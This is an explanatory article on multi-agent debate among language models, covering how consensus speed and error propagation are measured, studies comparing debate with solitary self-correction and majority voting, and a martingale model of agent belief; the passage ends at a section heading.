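# Debate and critique among language model agents: how fast they agree and how errors spread

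## How a debate among language models runs and how its speed and errors are measured

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It may answer the same question differently each time, because most systems choose each piece partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called the sampling temperature. Since 2023, researchers have tried to use this variation by running several copies of a model, or several different models, on one question, showing each one what the others wrote, and letting them all revise. This procedure is called multi-agent debate, and each copy or model taking part is called an agent.

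Debate is meant to let agents catch one another's mistakes. The agents usually end up agreeing, but their agreement does not guarantee that the answer is right, because they have read each other's work and no longer answer independently. Reading another agent's work can spread a mistake as well as a correction. Error propagation occurs when one agent's wrong answer or bad step spreads to agents that did not have it.

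Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, observed a simple case of one agent's error spreading to the others. Their agents started from random numbers between 0 and 100 and had to negotiate until they all held the same number. In one run, an agent wrongly predicted that the others were about to move to 81 and moved there itself, and the others gradually followed. The mistake did no harm because the task had no right or wrong number, but on an exam question the same pattern would leave the whole group with one agent's wrong answer.

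### The basic procedure

The usual form of debate began with Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. It ran as follows:

1. Each agent answered the question alone and wrote out its reasoning.
2. The software pasted the other agents' full responses into each agent's prompt and asked for an updated answer.
3. Each agent wrote a new response, and the exchange repeated for a fixed number of rounds.
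4. If the agents still differed at the end, the most common answer won.

Most of their experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds. In one worked example, two agents had to find the total number of gems in a chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent found the correct total, 175 + 140 + 280 = 595, on its first attempt. The other set up a wrong equation and reached 225 by guessing. After reading its partner's solution, it corrected the number of rubies but got the emeralds wrong, giving a total of 560. After one more exchange, it agreed on 595.

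It is hard to tell from such a transcript whether the second agent changed its answer because of the argument or because of the number. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in debates among three copies of a small open model. Agents that were about to change their answer were interrupted right after reading their peers and made to answer before writing any reasoning. This forced answer matched the one the agent would eventually write in 48% to 65% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 35% among agents that changed their answer with no peers to read. So a good part of the reasoning in a debate transcript probably elaborates on a choice the agent had already made by the time it finished reading its peers. The peers' arguments still matter, because in the same study a peer's reasoning without its final answer influenced the agent reading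 it more than the answer alone did.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, define the procedure formally for N agents. In round 0, each agent answers independently. In each later round t, each agent receives the question and the round t − 1 answers of the agents it can observe, including its own, and all agents update simultaneously. After T rounds, a voting function returns the most common answer. When T is zero, the procedure is a majority vote among agents that never communicated, so that vote is the natural baseline for a debate. In this literature, a majority vote selects the most common answer, even if fewer than half the agents hold it.

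Choi and colleagues also distinguish two measures that are both called accuracy. Agent accuracy is the average share of agents that are right, while vote accuracy is the share of questions on which the group's final answer is right. If three out of five agents are right on a question, agent accuracy for that question is 60% and the vote is correct. A debate can change either measure without changing the other.

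### A debate with a judge

In the other early form, the agents argue opposite sides and a separate agent judges the result. Liang, He and colleagues (2023) introduced this form in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* to fix a problem they had seen in self-correction, where an agent revises its own answer without seeing anyone else's. Once a model had settled on an answer, it tended to keep confirming it, even if the answer was wrong.

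The debate had an affirmative and a negative side, and the negative side had instructions to disagree. The debaters spoke one after another in a fixed order, and each could see the whole history. After each round, a judge decided whether a correct solution had emerged, and the debate ended if one had. If the debaters reached the round limit first, the judge extracted a final answer from everything they had written.

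One puzzle asks how many times a small circle revolves as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The correct answer is 4, but dividing the circumferences gives 3. A model correcting itself checked its formula, found no error, and kept its answer of 3. In the debate, the negative side objected that the small circle also makes one turn by travelling around the large one, and the judge accepted 4.

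When a judge decides the outcome, the debaters don't need to agree, so the speed of the debate depends partly on how quickly the judge decides. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) notes that this design gives the debate a clear rule for ending but leaves the decision to a single agent, which may have biases, such as favoring whichever argument comes first.

### Measuring agreement and its speed

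Strict consensus means that all agents give the same answer. Consensus strength measures the degree of agreement. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) defines it as the proportion of agents that give the group's most common answer. If five agents split three to two, their consensus strength is 60%.

Five agents split three, one and one have the same consensus strength, 60%, as five agents split three to two. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) uses a measure that distinguishes the two splits, the Shannon entropy of the votes. It is the sum of −p log p over all the answers, where p is the share of agents behind each answer. Entropy is zero when the agents are unanimous. In bits, it is about 0.97 for the three-to-two split and about 1.37 for the three-one-one split.

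These measurements only work if a program can determine whether two answers are the same. A program can do this for multiple-choice letters or numbers but not for free text, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses another language model to compare free-text answers. It instructs that model to accept aliases and spelling variants and to reject any answer that names a different person, date or number. Any mistakes the model makes in these comparisons affect the consensus figure.

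Consensus speed has no single definition. Researchers measure it in rounds, in the fall of disagreement per round, or in time and text.

One measure of a debate's speed is the number of rounds the agents take to reach a set level of agreement. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) set that level at more than half of the agents, more than 66%, or all of them. The groups had three members, so the two lower levels both required two agents to agree. On average, groups reached a decision in 1.42 rounds under consensus rules and 3.38 under voting rules. Most of this gap comes from the rules themselves, because the voting groups could not vote until after the third turn. Agents under the consensus rules also stated whether they agreed with the previous message, and that agreement is easier to obtain than the same answer from each agent separately.

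Measuring disagreement after each round shows how much it falls in each one, which a count of rounds to unanimity would miss. Liang and colleagues did a version of this by hand, marking whether successive positions conflicted over five forced rounds. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) did it on a larger scale. Seven agents, each on a model from a different company, judged whether pieces of computer code were correct, first without seeing the others' answers and then with the others' verdicts and reasons in view. On the 291 pieces of code with usable answers in every round, the share without a unanimous verdict fell from 60.5% to 4.8% after one round of debate, then to 1.4% and 0.7%. About 93% of the total fall came in the first round.

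A debate's speed can be measured by the time or text it uses as well as by its rounds, because some rounds use more than others. In the experiments of Bertalanič and Fortuna, ten agents each read the responses of nine others, and one of the models processed 18,240 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) per mathematics problem. It wrote only 2,428 of these and read the rest. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, counts model calls and clock time as well as rounds, and has a judge score the group's agreement between 0 and 1 after every round to decide when to stop. The judge adds one call per round, so a round with three agents takes four calls.

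Whatever the unit, the result depends heavily on which questions are included. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 hard multiple-choice questions and initially disagreed on only 1,048. They agreed on the other 79% before exchanging any messages. An average over all the questions makes the group look very quick to agree, mostly because it includes the questions on which the agents already agreed. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids this by defining the consensus rate as the share of initially split questions that end in full agreement. It separately reports the share of those new agreements that are correct.

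Missing answers cause a subtler distortion. Shu had to drop a piece of code whenever one agent's reply was unreadable, which happened far more often on contested cases. Comparing all 600 pieces at the start with those left after one round would have overstated the rise in unanimity by roughly 13 percentage points. Shu therefore used a fixed set of 291 pieces, though this set leans towards easy cases.

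Agents asked to think again may converge without any contact. In Shu's test on 280 pieces of code, reconsidering without contact with peers raised unanimity from 43.2% to 83.6%, about four fifths of the rise that full debate produced. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, 94% to 99% of the groups that began split were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, against about 36% when the agents revised alone for as many rounds. Shu's agents had only two verdicts to choose from and answered at temperature zero, which may account for part of the difference. Without a control in which agents revise alone, a measured speed of agreement combines the effect of the other agents with the effect of being asked again.

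### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Five agents might debate a question with one right answer, with three starting from that answer and two from the same error, fluently presented. In round 1, one of the three, with low confidence in its own working, reads the two derivations that lead to the same wrong number and switches to it. The remaining two are now in the minority, and they switch one at a time.

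| Round | Agents right | Agents wrong | Consensus strength | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 60% | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 60% | wrong |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 80% | wrong |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 100% | wrong |

Agent accuracy falls from 60% to zero while consensus strength rises to 100%. The first step is the most damaging because it changes a three-to-two majority for the right answer into a three-to-two majority for a wrong one. Consensus strength stays the same at that step because it measures only the size of the majority.

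Debate seems to reverse the initial majority less often than it preserves it. When groups in the study by Batra and colleagues began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. When a group agrees on a wrong answer, then, the majority was more often wrong from the start and the debate removed the dissent. Shu's panel, for example, was wrong on 24 pieces of code before the debate, but the vote was split on 16 of them, so anyone looking at the votes had some warning. After three rounds, accuracy had barely moved (from 91.8% to 92.4%), and the panel was wrong on 22 pieces, all by unanimous vote, so the votes no longer gave any warning.

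For this reason several studies now count unanimous wrong answers separately. Batra and colleagues found them 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after the same number of rounds of solitary revision. They also express the shared errors as a head count. Let ρ be the correlation between agents in being right or wrong on the same question. Three agents then carry the weight of

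3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters: three if their errors are unrelated, one if they always succeed and fail together. On questions that began in disagreement, twelve rounds of debate left three agents worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters. Agents revising alone were still worth 1.70 to 2.10. These were models of 8 to 10 billion parameters, small by current standards, and the exact values may not carry over to larger ones.

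Agreement can accompany better answers. Du and colleagues reported cases in which every agent started out wrong but the group reached the right answer. In a pilot on 50 difficult science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that unanimity and accuracy rose together over the first four rounds and then levelled off. However, when Du and colleagues worded their prompt so that agents held on to their own solutions more stubbornly, the groups took longer to agree and ended with better answers.

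### Vulnerability, recovery and where accuracy settles

Bertalanič and Fortuna define two rates that help explain why accuracy changes during a debate. The vulnerability rate, v, is the share of correct answers that agents change to wrong ones in the next round. The recovery rate, r, is the share of wrong answers that agents change to correct ones. In the five-agent example, one of the three correct agents switches to a wrong answer in round 1, so v is 33% in that round. No agent corrects a wrong answer in any round, so r is zero throughout.

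The two rates have different bases, and this is easy to overlook. Suppose that 60 answers out of 100 are correct, with v = 5% and r = 15%. The group loses 5% of 60, which is 3 answers, and gains 15% of 40, which is 6. Accuracy goes to 63%. If a is the share of correct answers now, then

next a = a(1 − v) + (1 − a)r

where the first term counts the correct answers that survive and the second the wrong ones that agents repair.

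Now suppose, purely as an illustration, that v and r stay the same in every round. Accuracy stops moving when losses equal gains, that is when av = (1 − a)r, and solving for a gives the level

a* = r / (r + v).

Subtract a* from both sides of the update rule and what remains is

next a − a* = (1 − v − r)(a − a*).

Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the final level by 1 − v − r. The sum of the two rates sets the speed, and their ratio sets the level. Here are three groups that all start at 60%:

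| | v = 5%, r = 15% | v = 30%, r = 30% | v = 15%, r = 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| After round 1 | 63.0% | 54.0% | 69.0% |
| After round 2 | 65.4% | 51.6% | 72.6% |
| After round 3 | 67.3% | 50.6% | 74.0% |
| Final level | 75% | 50% | 75% |

The group with rates of 5% and 15% approaches 75%, but its distance from that level shrinks only by a factor of 0.8 per round, so after three rounds it has covered about half the way. With both rates at 30%, the factor is 0.4, and the group is almost at its final level after three rounds, but that level is worse than where it started. The 30% group gets worse because its agents abandon correct answers as readily as wrong ones, not because it settles quickly. If both rates of the slow group were tripled, to 15% and 45%, it would still approach 75% and would nearly reach it by round 3.

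The same equation has been properly tested, but for agents working alone. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived it for self-correction, estimated the two rates from a single round of revision, and predicted accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy on a range of models and datasets. Artificially changing the starting accuracy did not affect the final accuracy, as the formula for a* implies.

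There is less reason to expect constant rates in a debate, because each agent reads a group whose answers keep changing. An agent revising alone in their setup saw only its own last answer, so its situation was the same in every round. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) uses a simple model of debate in which the chance that an agent answers correctly in the next round is e to the power −αE, where E is the number of wrong answers in the previous round and α is a positive constant. With α at 0.2, the chance of being right is 82% after one wrong answer and 55% after three. The paper assumes this formula for a proof rather than fitting it to data, and the formula is too optimistic in places, since it implies that a group with no wrong answers will never make an error. Unlike constant rates, though, it accounts for errors making further errors more likely. The starting point can therefore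 matter a great deal, and two groups with the same average rates may end with very different results. Measured rates also differ widely between models and tasks, with vulnerability ranging from about 7% to 70% in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments.

Even where the two-rate account fits well, it describes how accuracy settles, which can happen without the agents agreeing. If accuracy settles at 50% in groups of ten agents, every group may be split five against five, or half the groups may be unanimously right and the other half unanimously wrong. The equation gives the same result in both cases. Chen and colleagues saw an extreme case of a split group in their number game, where two easily swayed agents kept swapping numbers indefinitely. If the same pair did this on a question that one of them had right, both rates would be 100%, accuracy would be 50% in every round, and the two agents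 would never agree.

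## Ten identical agents in debate against agents that revise alone

Bertalanič and Fortuna tried to separate the effect of reading peers' work from the effect of getting more attempts at a question. They ran groups of ten copies of one model for three rounds and compared groups that debated with groups whose agents had as many attempts but never read each other's answers.

The experiments used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training): Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. One question set, GSM-Hard, has school arithmetic problems with much larger numbers than the originals. The other, MMLU-Hard, has multiple-choice questions on college mathematics and physics, econometrics, formal logic and accounting. In round 1, each agent answered alone in at most four lines and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. In rounds 2 and 3, each debating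 agent read its own last answer and those of its nine peers, along with a warning that the peers might be wrong. The most common answer after round 3 became the group's final answer.

Agents in this debate saw less of each other's reasoning than in the original version by Du and colleagues, where they read each other's full responses. The software cut each peer's reasons to 140 tokens, roughly a hundred words, which may have hidden the step an agent needed to check. It also listed the peers from most to least confident, which could have given the first one extra influence. The order probably mattered little for Qwen, because its agents gave a confidence of 100 for 82% of their first answers, and in more than half of its groups all ten agents stated the same confidence.

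### What the two controls isolate

The self-correction control used the same number of agents, the same number of rounds and the same final voting step as debate, so a difference in results between the two comes from agents reading their peers' text.

The peers' reasons make the prompt longer as well as more informative, so in the second control the software replaced them with reasons from unrelated problems. The agent still received a lot of worked reasoning. If debate did no better than this control, the content of the peers' reasoning would have brought no measurable benefit.

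The second control is less clean than the first. A solution to another problem still demonstrates arithmetic that an agent might imitate, as Bertalanič and Fortuna acknowledge. Unrelated reasoning can also disturb an agent in a way that padding does not. When Batra and colleagues inserted text before the forced answers of a different Qwen model, neutral filler left the difference in match rates between debate and solitary revision almost unchanged, but reasoning about another question cut it from 43 percentage points to 4.6.

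### More agreement, slightly lower accuracy

The main run used Qwen on 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, three times over.

| | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the group's answer | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Consensus strength | 83.5% | 73.0% | 71.4% |
| Tokens per problem | 18,240 | 5,396 | 13,410 |

Compared with self-correction, debate raised consensus strength by about ten points, lowered accuracy by about two points, and used 3.4 times as many tokens. The groups that read about unrelated problems did best.

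All three conditions did far better than a single agent answering once, which was right 25.6% of the time. A study that compared debate only with that single answer would have attributed a 33-point gain to debate, even though agents revising alone gained more. The first answers were unusually easy to improve. On 60% of the problems, none of the ten agents was right in round 1, and the four-line limit is a likely reason. One agent with ten times the output allowance and an instruction to check its work was right 43.5% of the time.

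On MMLU-Hard, self-correction scored 2.7 to 6.0 points higher than debate for all three models. These comparisons, like all others outside the main run, used only 100 sampled questions per run. The differences for Llama were small enough to be due to chance on both question sets.

Ministral's results on GSM-Hard were much worse and followed a different pattern. Compared with self-correction, debate lowered its consensus strength from 55.2% to 42.3% and its accuracy from 48.3% to 20.7%. The vulnerability rate in the last round was 70.0%, so an agent holding a correct answer usually abandoned it. Only 26.5% of the agents gave their peers' most common answer, so they weren't following a majority. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this contextual fragility, meaning that the longer prompt itself disrupts the agent's reasoning. The second control supports this explanation, because unrelated reasons in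 the prompt were enough to lower accuracy to 31.3%, a drop of 17 points compared with 27.6 under debate.

When Ministral's groups failed in debate, they had often started with a correct answer. On 100 problems that self-correction solved and debate did not, 96 of the debating groups had at least one correct agent in round 1, and 56 had a correct majority. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap in scores, since the three debate runs scored between 18% and 23% and the three self-correction runs between 44% and 55%.

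A token limit produced a similar-looking failure on MMLU-Hard. When agents could write only 350 tokens, 82% of Ministral's debating agents ran out of space before stating a final answer, and debate scored 26.3 points below self-correction. With 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank to 3.3 points. Almost all the answers on GSM-Hard were readable, so the cut-off does not explain the collapse there.

### Correct answers that lose the vote

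If one agent in ten has the right answer and the other nine agree on a wrong one, the vote misses a correct answer that the group had found. The oracle gap measures how often this happens. It is oracle accuracy minus the accuracy of the vote. Oracle accuracy is the share of questions on which at least one agent is right, which is the score a perfect selector would get by choosing among the agents' answers. On GSM-Hard, the gap was 32.3 points for Ministral (53.0% − 20.7%) and 5.7 points for Qwen (64.5% − 58.8%).

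Bertalanič and Fortuna take large gaps as a sign that debating groups discard correct reasoning in favour of early agreement. But the gap also depends on how varied the answers are. A unanimous group has no gap, whether it is right or wrong. If ten agents guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰), even though none of them knew the answer. On MMLU-Hard, all three models had larger gaps under self-correction than under debate, even though self-correction was more accurate. Qwen's gap was 21.0 points when its agents worked alone and 13.7 when they debated.

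Changes in oracle accuracy are more informative, at least on GSM-Hard, where a lucky guess is very unlikely. Between rounds 2 and 3 of debate, the share of problems with at least one correct Qwen agent fell from 66.3% to 64.5%, so more groups went from having a correct answer to having none than the reverse. Under self-correction, the share stayed at about 70%, although another table in the same paper gives 65.7% for the final round.

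### Fewer visible peers, more randomness and stronger models

Reading nine peers' responses takes a lot of compute and might overwhelm an agent. To test this, Bertalanič and Fortuna let each Qwen agent see only two or four randomly chosen peers.

| Visible peers | None (self-correction) | 2 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard: consensus strength | 73.0% | 78.4% | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| GSM-Hard: accuracy | 61.0% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
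| MMLU-Hard: consensus strength | 81.7% | 81.6% | 85.4% | 90.1% |
| MMLU-Hard: accuracy | 66.7% | 60.7% | 59.7% | 60.7% |

Showing agents more peers strengthened agreement but did not clearly change accuracy, and going from two peers to nine more than doubled the tokens used. On MMLU-Hard, showing agents just two peers lowered accuracy by six points, while consensus strength stayed the same as under self-correction. Stronger agreement therefore can't fully explain the loss on that set.

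More varied first answers barely improved debate on GSM-Hard, which weakens the possible objection that the agents were too alike from the start. Raising Qwen's sampling temperature from 0.4, the setting in the main experiments, to 0.7 lowered consensus strength in round 1 from 58.4% to 49.5%. By round 3, consensus strength was 82.5%, almost the same as at the lower temperature, and debate's accuracy was only half a point higher. A higher temperature does not, however, remove a bias that every copy shares. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored 61.7% at the higher temperature and self-correction scored 60.0%, but a difference of that size could easily be chance, and it arose mainly because self-correction had become worse.

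All of these models are small, and evidence on stronger ones is limited. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen showed the same pattern on GSM-Hard, with consensus strength reaching 96.5% and debate scoring 58.6% against 63.0% for self-correction. No group changed its answer between rounds 2 and 3. Qwen3-8B, run in a mode that writes out long reasoning before answering, did slightly worse with debate than with self-correction on GSM-Hard but better on MMLU-Hard, 90% against 87%. Each set had 100 questions, so that result mostly shows that the smaller models' losses may not carry over to models that reason at length.

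### Why agents that recover more often can still lose

In the last round of the main run, Qwen's debating agents corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and changed only 6.9% of their right answers to wrong ones, but their groups still did worse than agents that revised alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna argue that this happens because the vote settles on wrong answers, which cancels the individual agents' gains.

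The paper's appendices give vulnerability rates for the controls in this run, which were 6.2% for agents revising alone and 7.1% for agents reading unrelated reasons. Debating agents therefore lost correct answers about as often as agents with no relevant peers to read. The paper gives no recovery rate for either control, but agents revising alone must also have corrected many wrong answers, because Qwen's agents were right about 26% of the time on a first attempt and 54.0% of the time after revising alone. A recovery rate above the vulnerability rate is thus weak evidence for debate, since being asked again may account for most of the recovery.

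The recovery rate is a share of wrong answers, while the misled rate is a share of correct ones. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's recovery rate was again higher than its misled rate, at 18.9% against 12.9%. But about 60% of the answers were already correct, so the repairs (18.9% of the 40 wrong answers in every 100) and the losses (12.9% of the 60 correct ones) nearly cancelled out. By the same calculation, Ministral's agents became about two points less accurate on that set in the last round, even though they recovered at 17.7% and were misled at 14.8%. Individual agents therefore gained little accuracy on MMLU-Hard for the vote to cancel.

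Qwen's gain on GSM-Hard is real, and comparing agent accuracy with vote accuracy is useful there. Each cell below gives agent accuracy, then vote accuracy, after round 3.

| | Debate | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 56.1% → 58.8% | 54.0% → 61.0% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 36.9% → 39.3% | 32.2% → 41.0% |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 14.4% → 20.7% | 37.3% → 48.3% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 59.9% → 60.7% | 62.2% → 66.7% |
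| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 43.8% → 45.0% | 42.4% → 47.7% |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 59.0% → 62.0% | 63.5% → 65.3% |

On GSM-Hard, Qwen's debating agents were individually about two points more accurate than those revising alone. Voting added 2.7 points to the debaters' accuracy and 7.0 to the others', which put the agents revising alone ahead. Llama's agents show the same reversal on both sets. Ministral's do not, because its debaters were already far behind on GSM-Hard before voting.

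The explanation is partly right. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, the disadvantage appears at the vote, but the vote doesn't cancel the agents' gains, because it was still right more often than the average agent. It improved on the average agent by less because the agents had come to make the same mistakes. Suppose two groups of ten each have an average agent accuracy of 60%. In one, six agents are right on every question, so the vote is always right. In the other, all ten are right on the same 60% of questions and wrong on the rest, so the vote is right only 60% of the time.

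This is the loss of independence that Batra and colleagues measured in groups of three. The puzzle also appears in models other than Qwen. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) found that across 23 small open models, corrections outnumbered harmful changes, yet debate did not beat a vote among the same number of independent answers.

### Separating conformity from instability

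An agent that switches to its peers' answer might have changed its answer anyway. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe their main measure of conformity as the chance that an agent abandons its own reasoning for its peers' most common answer, and they report values of up to 85.5%. In their tests of the reasoning model, however, the measure counts every agent whose answer matches that of its peers, including agents that held it all along. In one round, the rate was 95.6% although only 5.2% of agents had changed their answer, so the rate can't show how much change the peers caused.

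*Not All Flips Are Conformity* separates the two causes by asking the same agent to reconsider the same question under three parallel conditions. In the first, the agent sees only its own earlier answer. In the second, it also sees its four peers' answers, and in the third, it sees their reasoning as well. The main test used GPT-4o at temperature zero on 1,040 questions on which its five agents had disagreed, giving 5,200 cases.

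When the agents reconsidered alone, they changed their answer in 37% of cases. Seeing their peers' answers raised this to 47%, and seeing their peers' reasoning raised it to 51%. Most of the changes in an ordinary debate log could therefore have happened without a debate. The paper counts a change as strict conformity only if the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers. Of the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer when alone, 960 (29.3%) met this test.

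Only 295 of these 960 switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Another 349 corrected a wrong answer, and the other 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. An earlier version of the paper called 63.6% of the switches harmful, which matches the share that ended in a wrong answer. Peers did not help more partly because they often had no correct answer to offer. Among agents that started out wrong and were stable on their own, 49% had no correct peer, and only 11% faced a correct majority.

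As with Qwen on GSM-Hard, reading peers' reasoning did not make the group more accurate, though here it did not make it less accurate either. On the disputed questions, individual agents were right 42.2% of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading their peers' reasoning. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both cases, and reading the reasoning took 57% more tokens.

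Whether a changed answer counts as instability or conformity depends partly on the wording of the prompt. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when told to "reconsider" and 8.8% when simply asked to answer again. It also depends on the model. On disputed questions from the main set, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Because the paper tests stability with a single call, some agents that it classes as conforming may just have varied from one call to the next.

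Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1 on the science questions made the agents less stable but no more likely to follow their peers. Solitary changes rose from 39% to 47%, while strict conformity went from 29% to 27%. Group size had no consistent effect on strict conformity, which ranged from 21% to 33% in groups of three to eleven agents.

One remedy is to tell agents to change an answer only for a concrete reason, not merely because others disagree. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* tried this on the fifth of cases in which an agent seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. Du and colleagues got better results by making agents more stubborn, but their prompts slowed the whole debate rather than targeting the agents most likely to switch. The targeted version failed because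 the features that predict a switch, such as how many peers disagree, are poor predictors of whether the new answer will be right.

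## Majority vote before debate against majority vote after it

Agents that revise alone still answer every question several times. Taking a majority vote on their first answers, with no revision, requires less computation. Choi and colleagues measured how much debate adds to that vote and offered a mathematical explanation of why it adds so little.

### Seven benchmarks with and without debate

Choi and colleagues had five copies of Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from seven benchmarks at a sampling temperature of 1.0, then debate for two, three or five rounds. The benchmarks covered arithmetic expressions, school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, commonsense questions, identifying the most likely continuation of a passage, and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two texts. In some groups, every agent read every other agent's responses. In others, the agents were arranged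 in a ring and read only their neighbours' responses, or a central agent combined everyone's responses. The researchers repeated the experiments with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| All-to-all debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| All-to-all debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
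| Ring, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Ring, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| Central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Central agent, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

Voting without debate scored highest for both models. With Qwen, its lead over two rounds of all-to-all debate came entirely from the arithmetic questions, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%, though longer debates scored lower (71.1% after five rounds). With Llama, the vote stayed ahead of debate even without arithmetic, at 69.7% against 67.2%.

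Voting works unusually well on arithmetic. A single Qwen agent got 81% of the expressions right, and its errors probably differed from one attempt to the next, so a wrong answer rarely won the vote. On passage continuation, copies of the model tended to pick the same wrong option, and voting raised accuracy only from 78.8% to 80.3%.

With stronger models, the two methods scored about the same. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 94.3% on school mathematics by voting and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, debate scored within about 1.5 points of the vote. Debate had its clearest advantage when the Qwen-7B agents were given different personas, such as doctor and psychologist, on the medical questions. Two rounds of debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%. Personas did not help on school mathematics, where debate scored 80.3% and the vote 93.7%.

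Part of the disagreement with earlier studies that favoured debate comes from the software that reads the answers. When Choi and colleagues used Du and colleagues' rules to extract final answers from free text, debate beat the vote on school mathematics by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told agents to finish with the answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Ferreira and colleagues found that their debate transcripts had grown, unnoticed, longer than the models could take in. Fixing this error moved debate from 1.8 points behind a vote of equal budget to level with it. A gap of a point or two in either direction may therefore come from the software rather than the method.

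### Belief as a set of counts

Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. The numbers work like counts of evidence. If the right answer has count a and all the counts add up to S, the agent gives the right answer with probability

p = a / S.

(Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these counts and then draws its answer from them, which gives the same p on average.) In each round, the agent takes its own answer and those of the other agents it can see, and adds one to an answer's count each time that answer appears, regardless of the reasons behind it.

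Take an agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so that p is 0.6. It sees five answers, each right with probability 0.6. On average three of them are right, so its expected new belief is (3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 6/10, the same as before. A single round may turn out quite differently:

| Right answers seen | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |
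| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |

The general proof takes two lines. Suppose the agent sees n answers, and let m be the average probability that the agents giving them are right. The expected number of right answers is nm, so

expected new p = (a + nm) / (S + n).

If m = p, this becomes (pS + np) / (S + n) = p, because a = pS. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, because each bet may raise or lower it but leaves it unchanged on average.

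The proof requires m = p, which means that the agents one agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Identical agents that all read one another always meet this condition, because they start with the same counts and add the same answers, but agents with different neighbours generally don't. If three agents in a line each start with one count for the right answer and one against, and only the agent at the left end answers correctly, their beliefs after one round are 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4, from left to right. The middle agent's belief is then 0.40, but the group it reads averages 0.38, so its expected belief falls in the next round.

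The model also assumes a fixed list of possible answers. Choi and colleagues suggest extending it to free text by grouping similar responses, and in their test on 30 news summaries, quality changed little over three rounds. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that creative writing has no right answer to count. The proof does not show that a judge's expected score for a story stays constant, so it leaves open whether debate improves the story.

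### What constant belief implies for the vote

Choi and colleagues conclude that the vote accounts for essentially all of the benefit. The theorem alone does not establish this, because it concerns the accuracy of the agents, not the accuracy of their vote.

In the model's example with counts of 3 and 2, five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time before any debate. After one round, all five share one of the new beliefs in the table. The average accuracy of the vote across those beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 66.7%. Debate therefore lowers the vote's accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, although the average agent is as accurate as before. This happens because all five agents have added the same sample of answers to their counts, so a misleading sample misleads all of them.

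The direction matches the experiments, and the mechanism is the loss of independence that Batra and colleagues measured. But a loss of this size cannot explain why Qwen fell from 99% to 76% on arithmetic.

### Drift in the measured accuracy

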